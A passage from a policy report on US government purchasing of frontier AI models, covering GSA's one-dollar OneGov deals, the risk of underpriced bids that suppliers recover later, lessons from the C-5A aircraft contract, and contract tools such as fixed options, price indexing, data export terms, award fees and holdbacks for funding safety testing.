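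GSA's claims about savings are hard to interpret because GSA doesn't explain in its announcements which price it used for comparison. In August 2026 an official put OneGov's savings at about $1.62 billion, of which $1.4 billion came from temporary AI discounts, according to Government Executive's *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (2026). That $1.4 billion is $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees with access. If GSA multiplied list prices by the number of people with access, most of the savings would be on subscriptions that agencies would never have bought.

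### Protests that never reached the price

Ask Sage, a small Virginia company that sells government users access to several AI models, challenged the deals almost immediately. It filed protests with GAO, which also hears complaints about federal contract awards. It argued that the offers broke pricing, security and competition rules and would lock agencies in. Washington Technology's *Protest hits GSA’s $1-a-year agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2025) quotes Ask Sage's chief executive, Nicolas Chaillan, complaining of "one-year deals with no clear understanding of year two, three, four or five". A third protest, against Google's offer, followed within days.

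GAO dismissed Ask Sage's protests over the OpenAI and Anthropic offers on 18 December 2025 without deciding whether the prices were proper. *Ask Sage, Inc* (2025) explains that GSA had changed the price list in an existing schedule contract with Carahsoft, a reseller, rather than awarding a new contract for ChatGPT, and GAO generally doesn't review changes to contracts already in force. Ask Sage argued that the change was big enough to count as new work, but GAO held that the company had no standing to make that argument. Because Ask Sage sold its own products through the same Carahsoft contract, it was a supplier to the contractor rather than a possible bidder.

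Ask Sage had a commercial reason to object to competitors' nearly free offers, but its question about later years was a good one, and the dismissals mean that no independent body has answered it. The dismissals also suggest a gap in the buying-in rule. If a reseller adds a very low price to a contract it already holds, the companies most likely to complain may have no right to a hearing at GAO, so the contracting officer is the only real safeguard.

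### Dependence or a cheap trial

Jessica Tillipman, whose work on military AI contracts appeared earlier, is the best-known critic of the dollar deals. In a March 2026 paper, quoted by FedScoop, she argues that a nominal price makes adoption look exciting and low-risk, while the "lifecycle costs, operational dependency, and reduced negotiating leverage" arrive later. The dependence she describes is behavioural, not necessarily technical. People store their projects in a tool, build their routines around it and don't want to start again. She thinks an agency should agree its later terms and make sure it can walk away before it adopts the product, when it has the most bargaining power.

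Microsoft made a similar offer to the US government after a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s, promising $150 million of technical services and a "free" security upgrade. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compares that offer with the OneGov deals and concludes that such offers are never really free. Dudley's earlier reporting for ProPublica described agencies that installed the upgrades and then found it too troublesome to leave when Microsoft began charging. Security software is much more deeply embedded in an agency's systems than a chatbot is, so the comparison probably overstates the danger of getting locked in for staff who only use ChatGPT to draft letters.

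Laura Stanton, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, said when it announced the OpenAI renewal that agencies needed to try the products before committing to a long purchase. This is a strong argument, because an agency that spends $24 million on the wrong model wastes far more than one that spends a dollar to find out that it doesn't suit. A year's trial also gives the agency records of its own use, which should help it forecast the bill. Stanton adds that agencies weaken the government's bargaining position when they buy separately through resellers. Some agencies have also used OneGov prices to negotiate discounts on their own contracts, according to Government Executive.

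Events at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) support both sides. HHS gave its workforce Claude in December 2025. In October 2026, with the dollar deal about to end, it announced it would award Anthropic a contract without competition because it needed "continuity of the existing Claude deployment". Tillipman called this an admission of dependence in FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026). She pointed out that HHS had described fairly general chatbot work, which other products could do. HHS later said the contract would last six months while it arranged a competition. It used a procedure for purchases under $350,000, so the amount is probably small.

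But HHS had already switched Claude off once, after President Trump banned Anthropic in February 2026, and was "able to muddle through", as the procurement lawyer David Timm put it in FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions*. The Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, began moving its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Gemini. For general office use, the disruption seems to have been bearable. Still, an agency that can manage without a product isn't necessarily willing to. HHS could apparently have switched again in October, but it asked for a contract without competition.

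Tillipman is right about the direction of the effect, since an agency has less bargaining power once its staff depend on a product. The evidence so far doesn't show that the effect is large for ordinary chatbots. It is probably larger for a system like the benefits office's, which reads case files and feeds its answers into other software.

### What the renewals reveal

OpenAI's renewal began on 1 October 2026 and runs for 27 months. OpenAI halved token prices and waived a $15 monthly fee per user, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agreement of 27 October also has no minimum purchase and covers its API, the interface through which other software uses Claude. Google extended its $0.47 price for the second time in November.

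None of this looks like the worst case in the invented purchase. Two suppliers still offer large discounts, the third has barely started charging, and an agency can stop buying tokens without paying a penalty. Because the market has several capable suppliers, a sharp price increase by one would give agencies a reason to switch to another. Agencies are paying more than a dollar, but that was expected, and a return to an ordinary commercial price isn't buying-in.

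The renewals don't rule out buying-in either, partly because both discounts are percentages of a list price that the supplier sets. If a developer charges $10 per million tokens, an agency with a 50% discount pays $5. If the developer then launches a successor at $14, the agency pays $7 at the same discount. GSA describes OpenAI's terms as "stable, discounted pricing", but it published only the percentage. The percentages also don't show which product is cheaper. A model listed at $8 with 40% off costs $4.80 per million tokens, less than a $10 model at half price. One model may also use twice as many tokens as the other to read the same letter.

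Falling prices make the evidence even harder to interpret, because the agency's bill can fall even if it has lost bargaining power. Suppose competition halves the price of the invented service, so that a new supplier would charge $24 million for the last two years instead of $48 million. The rival with the $10 million bid can now charge up to $39 million for those years, and the agency pays at most $49 million over three years. That is far less than $72 million, but $15 million of it could still be extra that the agency pays because switching suppliers would be expensive.

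An agency's bill can rise even when the price per token falls. AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, commonly use five to 30 times as many tokens as a simple chatbot question, according to McKinsey. If the price per token falls by 80% and the benefits office adopts an agent that uses ten times as many tokens for each letter, the cost per letter doubles. The US Army announced unlimited tokens for its staff in May 2026 and had used up its shared pool by mid-June, according to IBTimes UK's *US Army Reimposes AI Limits Weeks After Burning Through 'Unlimited' Token Pool* (2026).

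To judge whether the suppliers are recovering their losses, outsiders would need to know what agencies now pay and what the service costs to provide. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, said in December 2025 that he expected renewals to include such a breakdown, based on each agency's usage. The public announcements do not include one.

There also seems to be no published total for spending under the new terms as of early December 2026. Anthropic estimates that its 40% discount will save the government $1 billion, which implies that the government would use $2.5 billion of tokens at list price and pay $1.5 billion for them. The estimate is unverified, and it can't be converted to an annual figure because it doesn't specify a period. Still, it suggests that the company expects far more business than a one-dollar offer could support.

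Spending could also be lower than the suppliers hope. GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, expects the end of the introductory prices to slow federal AI use over the following eight to ten months, according to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*. A sharp cutback would be evidence that agencies don't depend heavily on these products, because agencies that did would keep using them after the price rose.

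### Safety work at a dollar

In the 2025 announcements, OpenAI offered training and a community for government users, and Anthropic offered technical support and a version of Claude for sensitive unclassified work that met FedRAMP's high security standard. Neither GSA announcement mentions safety evaluation of the model as an agency has configured it, red-teaming, or help with incidents beyond general support. Anthropic also promised "continuous updates as new capabilities are released", which are useful to staff but can make earlier tests out of date.

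Josh Gruenbaum, then a senior GSA official, said that ChatGPT had been "deployed and tested with responsible policy makers, with responsible legal folks", according to Fox News' *SCOOP*. That sounds more like a trial among office staff than an attempt to make the model leak a file. GSA also says its OneGov agreements have standard terms on support, patching and access controls, but these terms, like a FedRAMP certificate, provide little information about how a model responds to a hidden instruction.

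So the usual division applied, and each agency had to pay for any testing of its own configuration. The one-dollar price couldn't cover even a minute of a specialist's time. GAO found that agencies struggled with early testing and continuous evaluation of AI, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*, so much of this testing probably didn't happen. No public record shows how many of the 120 orders had a testing budget.

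A nominal price also makes most of the contract's financial remedies nearly worthless. The agency can ask for a price reduction of at most $1 if the service is defective, and can withhold at most $1 if a new version fails its acceptance test. A cap on decommissioning costs at 25% of the order, like the one in the GSA LLM clause, would be 25 cents. The supplier's main reason to perform well is the hope of a profitable renewal, which can be a strong incentive but works only for faults the agency notices before it renews.

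One advantage of the trial year for safety was that agencies paid a flat dollar, so test runs probably cost them nothing extra. Under the renewals, the $100,000 round of test runs described earlier would cost $50,000 with OpenAI's discount and $60,000 with Anthropic's, if both had the same list price. An agency that waited until the renewal to start testing missed a year of nearly free usage.

An agency offered a service for $1 can still buy the safety work separately. In the invented purchase, it could pay the $1 and hire an independent company for $4 million to test the model as the agency has configured it. The agency would spend $4,000,001 in the first year, almost $20 million less than the ordinary bid, and would have its own test results before deciding whether to renew. The budget is the likely obstacle, since an official who has just announced a one-dollar deal may not have asked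 for another $4 million.

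## Setting the price of later years: the C-5A aircraft and other repriced contracts

OpenAI and Anthropic set the prices of their federal renewals after agencies had used their products for a year. An agency can instead fix the price of later years before it signs, while it can still choose another supplier. The US Air Force tried this in 1965, when it hired Lockheed to develop and build the C-5A, a transport aircraft for equipment too large for its existing jets. But a formula in the contract let Lockheed's early cost overruns raise its later price. The two sides eventually settled on terms that left the government to pay for a serious defect in the wings.

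### One contract for development and production

The C-5A contract was meant to prevent buying-in. In the 1950s and early 1960s, the Pentagon usually held a competition for developing a weapon and then negotiated production with the winner, which by then had a large technical lead. Companies deliberately underbid for development because they expected to recover the loss in production, according to GAO's *C-5A Wing Modification* (1982). The C-5A contract used a new approach called total package procurement, in which bidders had to commit to cost, schedule and performance for both stages while they were still competing.

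The contract covered five test aircraft and 53 production aircraft, known as Run A. It also set an option price for 57 more (Run B) and a planning formula for a possible 85 after that. The target cost of development and Run A was about $1.3 billion, with a ceiling of about $1.7 billion.

Lockheed's offer was about $300 million below Boeing's. (Time magazine's *Aviation* reported at the time that Lockheed's bid for 58 aircraft was $250 million below the next lowest.) The board that evaluated the bids still unanimously recommended Boeing. On 1 September 1965 the Air Force had told Boeing, Lockheed and Douglas what was wrong with their designs, and three days later Lockheed submitted a substantially different aircraft with 600 square feet more wing. The board warned that this design was heavier than the others, would probably be late and was more likely to exceed its target cost. The Pentagon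 chose Lockheed, partly because of its lower price.

Lockheed seems to have underbid partly by mistake and partly on purpose. It had entered its subcontract costs at 10% below the lowest bids it had received, because it expected to bargain its subcontractors down, and it underestimated the engineering hours. Then the Vietnam War pushed up wages and the price of parts. By late 1968 the projected overrun was about $2 billion, compared with a target of $2.272 billion for development and both runs, including engines. (EBSCO, which publishes research summaries, gives an overrun of $2.1 billion on an estimate of $1.9 billion for 115 aircraft, a figure that may leave out the engines.)

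The Air Force had adopted a policy of "disengagement", staying out of Lockheed's decisions so that Lockheed would remain fully responsible for them. Costs were visibly rising in early 1966, but the Air Force's programme office didn't learn until early 1968 that they might exceed the ceiling.

### How an overrun could raise the next price

The contract adjusted the option price for Run B by the ratio of Run A's actual cost to its target cost, so if Run A cost more than planned, Run B's price went up too. A formula like this has a legitimate purpose, because a company quoting a price years before it builds the aircraft can't foresee inflation or every technical problem. Without some adjustment, it would either add a large margin or risk bankruptcy.

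The adjustment was too large. GAO reports that if the Air Force ordered 33 or more Run B aircraft, each extra dollar Lockheed spent on Run A would raise the contract's ceiling price by more than a dollar. A supplier whose costs are already above the ceiling is paid the ceiling price, so Lockheed could have gained by overspending.

The actual formula was complicated, but a rough calculation shows how much the size of the order mattered. If an extra dollar spent on Run A raised the ceiling by one dollar for an order of 33 aircraft, and this effect grew in proportion to the number ordered, the same dollar would have raised the ceiling by about 70 cents for 23 aircraft and about $1.73 for all 57. With the full order, Lockheed could have spent another $100 million on Run A and received $173 million more.

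GAO gives other causes for the overrun and doesn't report that Lockheed padded its costs to exploit the formula. But the risk that it might was one reason the Air Force cut its order to 23 Run B aircraft in 1969, along with rising costs, a tight budget and a new assessment of how many aircraft it needed. Lockheed replied that the Air Force had already exercised the option for all 57 and then cancelled part of the order. If so, the formula should apply as though the Air Force were buying all 57.

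The same formula would work even worse in the hypothetical AI purchase, because two option years follow a single base year. Suppose the contract sets the price of the option years at $48 million times the ratio of the supplier's actual first-year cost to the expected $24 million. A supplier that spends an extra $1 million in the first year then raises the later price by $2 million. Even if it bears the first-year overrun itself, it ends up $1 million ahead, provided its later costs don't rise. If the contract raised the later price by only half the percentage overrun, the supplier would gain nothing by overspending, but it would have no reason to save money either.

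### The $200 million settlement

Lockheed took the dispute over Run B to the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals in January 1970. By then it was running out of money on several military programmes, and auditors concluded that it couldn't finish the C-5A without federal financing.

The Air Force had already raised the contract's ceiling price by $557 million between February 1970 and May 1971, according to a GAO letter to Senator William Proxmire. Of this, $300 million was an interim repricing of Run B, $143 million was for abnormal inflation, and $114 million was for changes and provisional items that didn't yet have firm prices. The Air Force also made another $148 million available by relaxing a limit on progress payments, which reimburse a supplier for unfinished work. It told GAO that cutting off the money would halt production and greatly increase the eventual cost.

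In May 1971 the Air Force and Lockheed replaced the fixed-price contract with one that reimbursed Lockheed's costs, less a fixed loss of $200 million. They had estimated that the dispute over the formula could end anywhere from a $25 million recovery for Lockheed to a $480 million loss. The $200 million was close to the middle of that range, so the settlement looks fairly reasonable on price alone.

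The government gave up more on defects. The settlement released Lockheed from liability for faults in aircraft that the Air Force had already accepted. For later deliveries, Lockheed had to correct faults without earning a fee, but the government would reimburse its costs. Two test wings failed within the next four months.

A government agency buying a frontier model is in a much better position than the Air Force was with the C-5A. Only Lockheed could finish the plane, and the Air Force was the plane's only customer. Several companies sell capable language models to millions of customers, and the agency can usually decline the next option year. But if the benefits office has to renegotiate with a supplier that is losing money, it should negotiate the price separately from responsibility for faults. It can pay more for the coming year without giving up its claims over a model whose tests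 aren't finished.

### Thinner wings and late tests

The wing failures began with the design change of September 1965. The larger wing helped raise the C-5A's guaranteed empty weight from about 302,000 pounds in Lockheed's first proposal to 318,000 in the contract, and changes to reduce drag added more weight. In June 1966 Lockheed asked the Air Force to relax 16 specifications. In February 1967 the Air Force gave Lockheed 30 days to produce a plan for meeting its guarantees or risk losing the contract.

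Lockheed cut about 10,000 pounds from the aircraft's weight by using thinner aluminium in the wings than the contract required, but this put more stress on the metal. Lockheed hoped that new fasteners and better manufacturing would make up for it. In April 1967 an advisory group of more than 20 experts warned that the company might need an entirely new wing structure if it had misjudged the loads. The group suggested testing the wings earlier, but Lockheed said its production schedule made this impossible.

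The fatigue tests, which repeatedly bend a wing to simulate years of flying, began in January 1970. By September 1971, cracks had spread through the inner and centre sections after the equivalent of 3,750 flying hours, while the Air Force wanted 30,000. Another wing broke at 126% of its design load when it should have survived 150%, and the Air Force limited the aircraft to 80% of the specified payload. It had already accepted 40 of the 81 aircraft. The repair programme replaced most of the wing structure on the 77 remaining aircraft at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion, or about $19 million each.

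GAO traced the thinner metal to the weight guarantees, not to a wish to save money. Some of Lockheed's other weight reductions, such as using more titanium, raised its costs. The wing is therefore poor evidence that an underpriced bid makes a company cut safety, and better evidence for Holmström and Milgrom's argument about tasks that are easy and hard to measure. The Air Force could weigh an aircraft on delivery and measure its landing distance, and the contract set damages of $12,000 a day for each late aircraft. Nobody could measure the life of the wing until years later. A developer that promises fast answers and few refusals could similarly loosen a safeguard whose weakness won't show up in the monthly figures.

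GAO also concluded that the Air Force didn't need its own facility for testing wings, because the C-5A tests had been good enough but too late. That conclusion is hard to apply to red-teaming, where the buyer can't judge the quality of a test by looking for cracks, but the point about timing still applies. The Air Force now requires at least one lifetime of fatigue testing before it decides on production. The benefits office could likewise schedule a full round of tests to finish a month before it has to decide on each option year.

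Lockheed also earned money from the repair. No other company wanted to compete for the design work, since only Lockheed had the knowledge and equipment to do it cheaply enough and on time. GAO's *C-5A Wing Modification Program* (1983) found that the old contract obliged Lockheed to do a substantial part of the repair at cost, without a fee. The Air Force hadn't recognised this and had signed new contracts with about $150 million in fees, which GAO saw no legal way to avoid. An agency that pays extra for a model repair should first check whether the supplier already owes it.

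### A later price that was too high

The Air Force had the opposite problem with the next version, the C-5B. In 1982 it ordered 50 for $7.8 billion, an amount that included projected inflation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probers Allege Profit Bonanza by Lockheed*. Inflation turned out to be much lower than most people had expected. Air Force officials asked for a lower price on the last option, 21 aircraft for $2.2 billion, but Lockheed said it had no intention of reducing the price.

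GAO's *The Air Force's C-5B Should Cost Study* (1986) found that the Air Force had worried that Lockheed's costs would fall well below the fixed price. The Air Force had negotiated a profit of 15%. When it began to expect a higher profit, it added a clause to share any profit above 17% instead of renegotiating the contract, but it later asked Lockheed for a new proposal.

The C-5B contract resembles a contract for frontier AI more closely than the C-5A contract does, at least in its price. The cost of a given level of AI capability has been falling quickly, so the main risk in fixing a price for later years is that the agency will pay too much. The agency doesn't have to exercise an option, but if switching suppliers is expensive, the current supplier may guess that it will.

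### Cable television and infrastructure concessions

The economic theory of bidding for long contracts comes partly from debates about public utilities. Crocker and Masten (1996) trace many of its central arguments to a 1968 proposal by Harold Demsetz. He suggested that where only one company can sensibly serve a town, the government can award the right to serve it to the company that offers the best price. Companies then compete for the contract, even though the winner has no competitors afterwards.

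Williamson (1976), in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies*, tested this idea against the cable television franchise in Oakland, California. The winner had offered a very low price, but it fell behind schedule and asked for easier terms. The city could have withdrawn the franchise, at the risk of a legal dispute and further delay, but it let the company build a less ambitious system instead. The city had chosen the company with the best promises but had little means of enforcing them once work began.

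London Underground invited bids for a 30-year contract to run and renew its electricity network, and *Competitive Bidding for a Long-term Electricity Distribution Contract* found that the problems seen in Oakland didn't arise. These two cases can't show which outcome is normal.

The World Bank economist J. Luis Guasch collected much broader evidence in *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (2004). He studied more than 1,000 concessions in Latin America and the Caribbean. Under a concession, a company runs a public service and usually invests in it. Governments and companies renegotiated about 30% of these contracts, including 55% of those in transport and 74% of those in water and sanitation. The first renegotiation came an average of 2.2 years after the award, which would be early in the third year of a three-year AI contract.

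A city can't quickly switch water suppliers, because the company's pipes stay in the ground, whereas an agency that changes AI suppliers can reuse some of its software connections, staff training and test results. Without telecommunications, the share of renegotiated concessions rises to over 40%, so telecommunications contracts must have been renegotiated much less often. Customers in that sector often had more than one company to choose from, as buyers of AI do. The high rates for water are therefore probably a poor forecast for AI, but the speed of renegotiation is a useful warning, since many of these companies had signed for 20 years or more.

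### The $10 million bidder with fixed option prices

In the hypothetical purchase, the rival that bids $10 million for the first year and leaves its later prices open can collect up to $73 million over three years if switching would cost the agency $15 million.

If the agency requires a firm price of $24 million for each option year, the rival receives $10 million + $24 million + $24 million, or $58 million. Doing all the work costs it $72 million, or $60 million without the safety work. If the agency also moves safety work to a separate cost-reimbursed line (the third row of the table), the rival charges $6 million for the service in the first year and $20 million in each later year. The agency then repays up to $4 million a year for safety work that the rival actually does.

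| Price of later years | Supplier receives | Result if it does all the work | Result if it drops the safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left open | $73 million | +$1 million | +$13 million |
| Options at $24 million | $58 million | −$14 million | −$2 million |
| Options at $20 million, safety costs repaid separately | $58 million, or $46 million without safety work | −$14 million | −$14 million |

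Fixed options take $15 million from the rival whether or not it does the safety work. Buying-in no longer pays, so a rival that planned to recover its loss from this agency will probably raise its bid or withdraw. But in the second row it can still save the same $12 million by dropping the safety work, and it needs the money more because it is losing $14 million. Only the separate line removes the reward for skipping tests, and it does so only if the contractor bills honestly.

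A supplier might also refuse to continue at the agreed price. In this example it has little reason to, because the $14 million loss falls entirely in the first year, and $24 million a year then covers its costs. But if its costs rose to $30 million a year, it would lose another $12 million over the remaining two years, and a threat to leave would be believable. The agency could terminate the contract for cause and claim the extra cost of a replacement, but a supplier that has run out of money can't pay. The agency might then agree to cover the loss, as the Air Force did with Lockheed. A bidder that offers $10 million a year for all three years would expect to lose money in the later years from the start, so its fixed prices would protect the agency less than prices that cover the supplier's later costs.

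Options bind the supplier but not the agency, which helps the agency when prices are falling. If competition halves the cost of the whole service, moving to a new supplier for the last two years would cost $39 million in all, and the agency can use that figure to ask for a reduction from $48 million. It may not get one, as the C-5B shows, but it could then switch suppliers and save $9 million.

### Ceilings and indexing

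Instead of negotiating the price later, the agency can use an indexed contract, in which part of the price follows the market by rising and falling with a published figure. The US Air Force has used such clauses for inflation. The Congressional Budget Office, which analyses spending for Congress, notes that the Air Force often offered one in return for a lower price. This exchange is reasonable because the contractor no longer has to charge for the risk of inflation.

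Unlike the price under the C-5A formula, an index doesn't rise because the supplier spends more. For a frontier model, the index could be the average published token price of comparable models from three developers. The supplier's own list price, on which the OneGov discounts are based, would be a bad choice because the supplier sets it.

A token-price index should adjust only the part of the contract price that depends on token prices. Suppose $12 million of the yearly $20 million service price pays for running the model, and $8 million pays for support, hosting and connections to the agency's software. If market token prices fall by 40%, the indexed price is $7.2 million + $8 million, or $15.2 million. If they rise by 25%, it is $23 million. The agency can also cap the indexed price at $20 million.

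| Pricing rule for the service | Market token prices fall 40% | Market token prices rise 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed option | $20.0 million | $20.0 million |
| Index | $15.2 million | $23.0 million |
| Index with a $20 million ceiling | $15.2 million | $20.0 million |

A bidder will charge something for the ceiling, because it bears any cost increases and passes on any savings. The charge should be small while most people expect token prices to fall, though a shortage of computing chips could change that.

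The index should exclude safety work, because the cost of specialists who invent attacks doesn't fall 40% when token prices do. If the agency applied the index to the full $24 million, a 40% fall would reduce the price to $14.4 million. The supplier's costs would be $19.2 million: $7.2 million for the model, $8 million for support and $4 million for safety work. The shortfall of $4.8 million would be larger than the whole safety budget, and the supplier would find it easiest to cut work that nobody checks.

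Choosing the comparable models will cause arguments, partly because models need different numbers of tokens to read the same letter. The benefits office could index the cost per letter instead. Once a year, it would run the same 1,000 sample letters through each of the three models and multiply the tokens used by the published price per token. This would cost little and would also show if an update made the supplier's own model use more tokens per letter.

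Inflation clauses in aircraft contracts typically make no adjustment for the first two years. The same delay would leave most of a three-year AI contract unadjusted, so an AI index should take effect from the first option year.

### Safety duties added after award

The work can change even if the agency fixes or indexes the price for later years. A new attack method may appear, or OMB may issue another memorandum. Under the usual commercial terms, both sides must agree to a change, so the supplier can refuse a new testing duty or set its own price for it.

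An option doesn't solve this, because US contract law generally requires the government to exercise an option exactly as written. If the benefits office orders the second year on condition that the supplier also accepts new red-teaming, the supplier can treat the order as a new offer and quote a new price for everything.

Suppose the new duty would cost $2 million over the two option years. A replacement supplier would charge $50 million for the service and the new duty together, and switching would cost another $15 million. The agency should therefore be willing to pay its present supplier up to $65 million. That is $17 million more than the agreed price of the options, for a duty that costs $2 million. A supplier that had lost money on its first-year price could use the difference to recover its loss.

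Contract changes cost money even when neither side exploits them. In the 2014 published version of their highway repair study, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis estimated that the disruption and haggling caused by changes cost 7.5% to 14% of the winning bid, on top of the changed work itself. The same share of the $72 million purchase would be $5.4 million to $10.1 million. Disputes about paving should be easier to settle than disputes about model testing, because paving is easier to measure. But a change to a road can leave crews and machines idle, while a change to a test plan usually doesn't. The percentages are a reason to agree on a procedure for changes in advance, but they shouldn't be used as an estimate for AI.

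The text below is a specimen for the benefits office, with invented numbers.

> 1. **Baseline.** An annex lists every safety duty included in the price at award. Any duty not listed is new.
> 2. **Order.** The Agency may order a new safety duty in writing when a law, government policy, incident or newly discovered method of attack makes it necessary. The Supplier begins within 15 days, even if the parties disagree about the price.
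> 3. **Price.** The Agency pays $500,000 for each additional round of scripted tests and the actual cost, without profit, of other new work.
> 4. **Supplier's changes.** If the Supplier's own change to the model made the duty necessary, the Supplier pays half.
> 5. **Limit.** New duties may not add more than $2 million a year. Above that amount, the parties must agree on a price, and either may decline the next option year without penalty.

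With two extra rounds a year, the agency pays $1 million a year and doesn't have to negotiate with a supplier that knows how expensive it would be for the agency to switch. The limit protects the supplier from an agency that keeps adding work. The supplier will still be reluctant to give up its profit on the new work, and allowing it a fixed margin of perhaps 8% would cost the agency little. Paragraph 5 gives the supplier a right to leave that an ordinary option wouldn't, which is a real disadvantage for the agency. A small agency with no practical alternative might prefer a higher limit.

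### Leaving with the data

The calculations of later prices all depend on the switching cost, which the agency can reduce before it signs. Suppose the contract requires documented, standard interfaces, a complete export of the agency's data and help during the move. If these terms cut the cost of rebuilding connections from $6 million to $3 million, and the cost of running two systems side by side from $3 million to $1 million, the switching cost falls from $15 million to $10 million. A supplier with open later prices could then charge at most $58 million for years two and three, instead of $63 million. The bidder that originally offered $10 million would receive $68 million in total and lose $4 million if it did all the work.

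The GSA LLM clause covers parts of this by giving the government ownership of the model's outputs and letting it recover some decommissioning costs after certain failures. But the supplier must delete government data when the contract ends, which could destroy material the next supplier needs unless the contracting officer postpones the deletion. OMB's purchasing memorandum mentions portability among the protections against lock-in and leaves agencies to write the details.

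The benefits office should specify the format, price and deadline of an export in its order, because ownership alone doesn't settle them. The order should also bar deletion until the office has checked the files. The office needs the case records, the standing instructions, the settings of each filter, the examples used to train any special version, and the test letters with their results. It should also ask for copies of the logs, which the clause doesn't give it. It probably can't get the model, because a developer of a closed model won't hand over the weights.

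Some of this will be less useful with a different model. Standing instructions that work well with Claude may work badly with Gemini, and the new model will need its own tests. Staff will need retraining whatever the contract says. The old test letters should keep most of their value, since the office can test the new model with the same hidden instructions and compare the results.

The office could ask for a trial export four months before each option decision and try to load it into another system. If half the case notes arrive without their dates, the office still has time to get them corrected before deciding whether to order another year.

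## Adding incentives: fees, holdbacks, insurance, second suppliers and paid pauses

If an agency can take its data and move to another supplier, its current supplier has a reason to do acceptable safety work but little reason to do better. The agency can encourage better work by paying extra for it or by making part of the price depend on it.

Most published proposals for making AI safer through government purchasing set conditions for winning a contract but don't change what the supplier earns afterwards. In *FLI Response to OMB*, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, asked for a risk assessment of AI purchases and tighter limits on waivers. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) suggests requiring suppliers to meet set risk benchmarks, much as defence suppliers already follow strict purchasing rules, but says this would first need generally accepted measures of AI safety. In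 *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments require independent audits of the developers they buy from, above all for health and defence, and insist on insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

The table compares these proposals with six ways to reward safety within a contract. Most of the six are ordinary procurement tools that nobody seems to have proposed for this purpose.

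| Structure | Proposal for government AI contracts | Where buyers use something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Award fee for safety work | Apparently none | US defence contracts |
| Holdback | Apparently none | Construction |
| Compulsory insurance or bond | Insurance: Brundage and colleagues. Bonds: apparently none | Construction |
| Evaluator paid from a common fund | Brundage and colleagues list ways to pay auditors but recommend none | Pollution audits in an Indian experiment |
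| Second supplier kept ready | Apparently none as a reward for safety | Fighter engines, NASA crew flights |
| Paid safety pause | Apparently none | Stoppages ordered by the government |

### Award fees

An award fee is an extra payment whose size a government official decides after judging the work. The contract states the maximum fee, how often the official decides and what the official will consider. Because the criteria can be subjective, award-fee contracts give the official more power than almost any other type of contract, according to SpaceNews. Award fees should suit red-teaming, since an expert can recognise an inventive attack that nobody could have specified in advance.

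The US Defense Department's record with award fees is discouraging. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) sampled 93 of 597 contracts with award or incentive fees and found that the department usually paid most of the available award fee regardless of how the programme turned out. In later testimony, GAO estimated that the department had paid $8 billion in this way. That figure includes fees for programmes that went well, so it doesn't measure waste. But the department had no data showing that the fees improved contractors' work.

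GAO blamed the way officials used the fees. Officials judged contractors on criteria only loosely connected with cost, schedule or capability, and paid a large part of the fee for work they rated merely satisfactory. They also let contractors try again to earn fees they had missed, a practice known as rollover.

The department tightened its rules in 2006 and 2007, telling officials to link fees to results, such as a successful demonstration, and to allow rollover only in exceptional cases. Officials also had to explain in writing why they couldn't use objective targets instead. Congress responded to rollover by cutting one year's budget for the Joint Strike Fighter by almost $65 million, according to GAO's *Using Award and Incentive Fees Appropriately*. A 2009 change to the FAR then banned rollover altogether, though an agency should check whether the rewritten FAR still does.

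The department didn't accept GAO's advice to pay no award fee for satisfactory work. Its 2007 rules still allowed up to half the fee for such work, which can remove the incentive to do better. Suppose the benefits office in the invented purchase offers an award fee of up to $500,000 every six months. By assigning its best specialists to the office's tests, the supplier could raise its work from satisfactory to excellent, but it would give up an extra $300,000 they could earn on another project. If satisfactory work already earns $250,000, excellent work adds only another $250,000, so the supplier puts the specialists on the other project. If satisfactory work earns nothing, the supplier should assign them to the tests as long as it sees at least a 60% chance that the official will recognise the work as excellent.

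That 60% may be optimistic for an official who has never tested a model. The office's independent testing company could help by checking which serious weaknesses the supplier found and reported, and how quickly it repaired them. Paying a set amount for each weakness would lead the supplier to report hundreds of trivial ones, and paying for a low number of incidents would encourage it not to report them. The FAR has traditionally allowed award fees in commercial contracts if they don't depend on cost, so an agency that buys model access as a commercial service may be able to use one.

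### Holdbacks and undisclosed incidents

In construction, customers often withhold 5% or 10% of each payment until the builder has finished the work and fixed any defects. The benefits office could withhold 5% of the yearly $24 million, or $1.2 million, and release it six months after the year ends if no undisclosed incident has come to light.

The word "undisclosed" is essential because, if any incident forfeited the money, a supplier that found a leak would lose $1.2 million by reporting it. Even with that word, the supplier may gain by hiding the leak. Suppose reporting would cost $2 million in repairs and price reductions, and there is a 30% chance that the leak will come out anyway. Hiding it would then have an expected cost of 30% of $3.2 million (the $2 million plus the forfeited $1.2 million), or $960,000, which is less than half the cost of reporting.

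To make reporting the cheaper choice, the office would have to raise the holdback to about $4.7 million, nearly a fifth of the yearly price, or keep it at $1.2 million and raise the chance of discovery to 62.5%. The second is probably more realistic. For example, the office could give its testing company copies of the logs, so that the supplier isn't the only one able to find a leak.

Before releasing the money, the government could also require the supplier to sign a statement that it had reviewed its logs every week and reported every incident it found. The weekly review would prevent a supplier from qualifying for the money by not looking for incidents. A knowingly false statement made to obtain federal money can lead to triple damages under the False Claims Act, and an employee who exposes the fraud can receive part of what the government recovers. Brundage and colleagues suggest whistleblower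 bounties for a related problem, developers leaving information out of an audit.

They also point out that developers can face a media backlash when they report safety incidents. A holdback can't remove that cost, and for a large developer it may outweigh the $1.2 million. The money matters more to a small integrator, which may also struggle to wait for it. (At 8% interest, the delay itself costs only $48,000.)

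Construction experience is a weak guide here because an owner can see a leaking roof, but a leak from an AI model may leave no trace outside the supplier's records.

### Compulsory insurance and bonds

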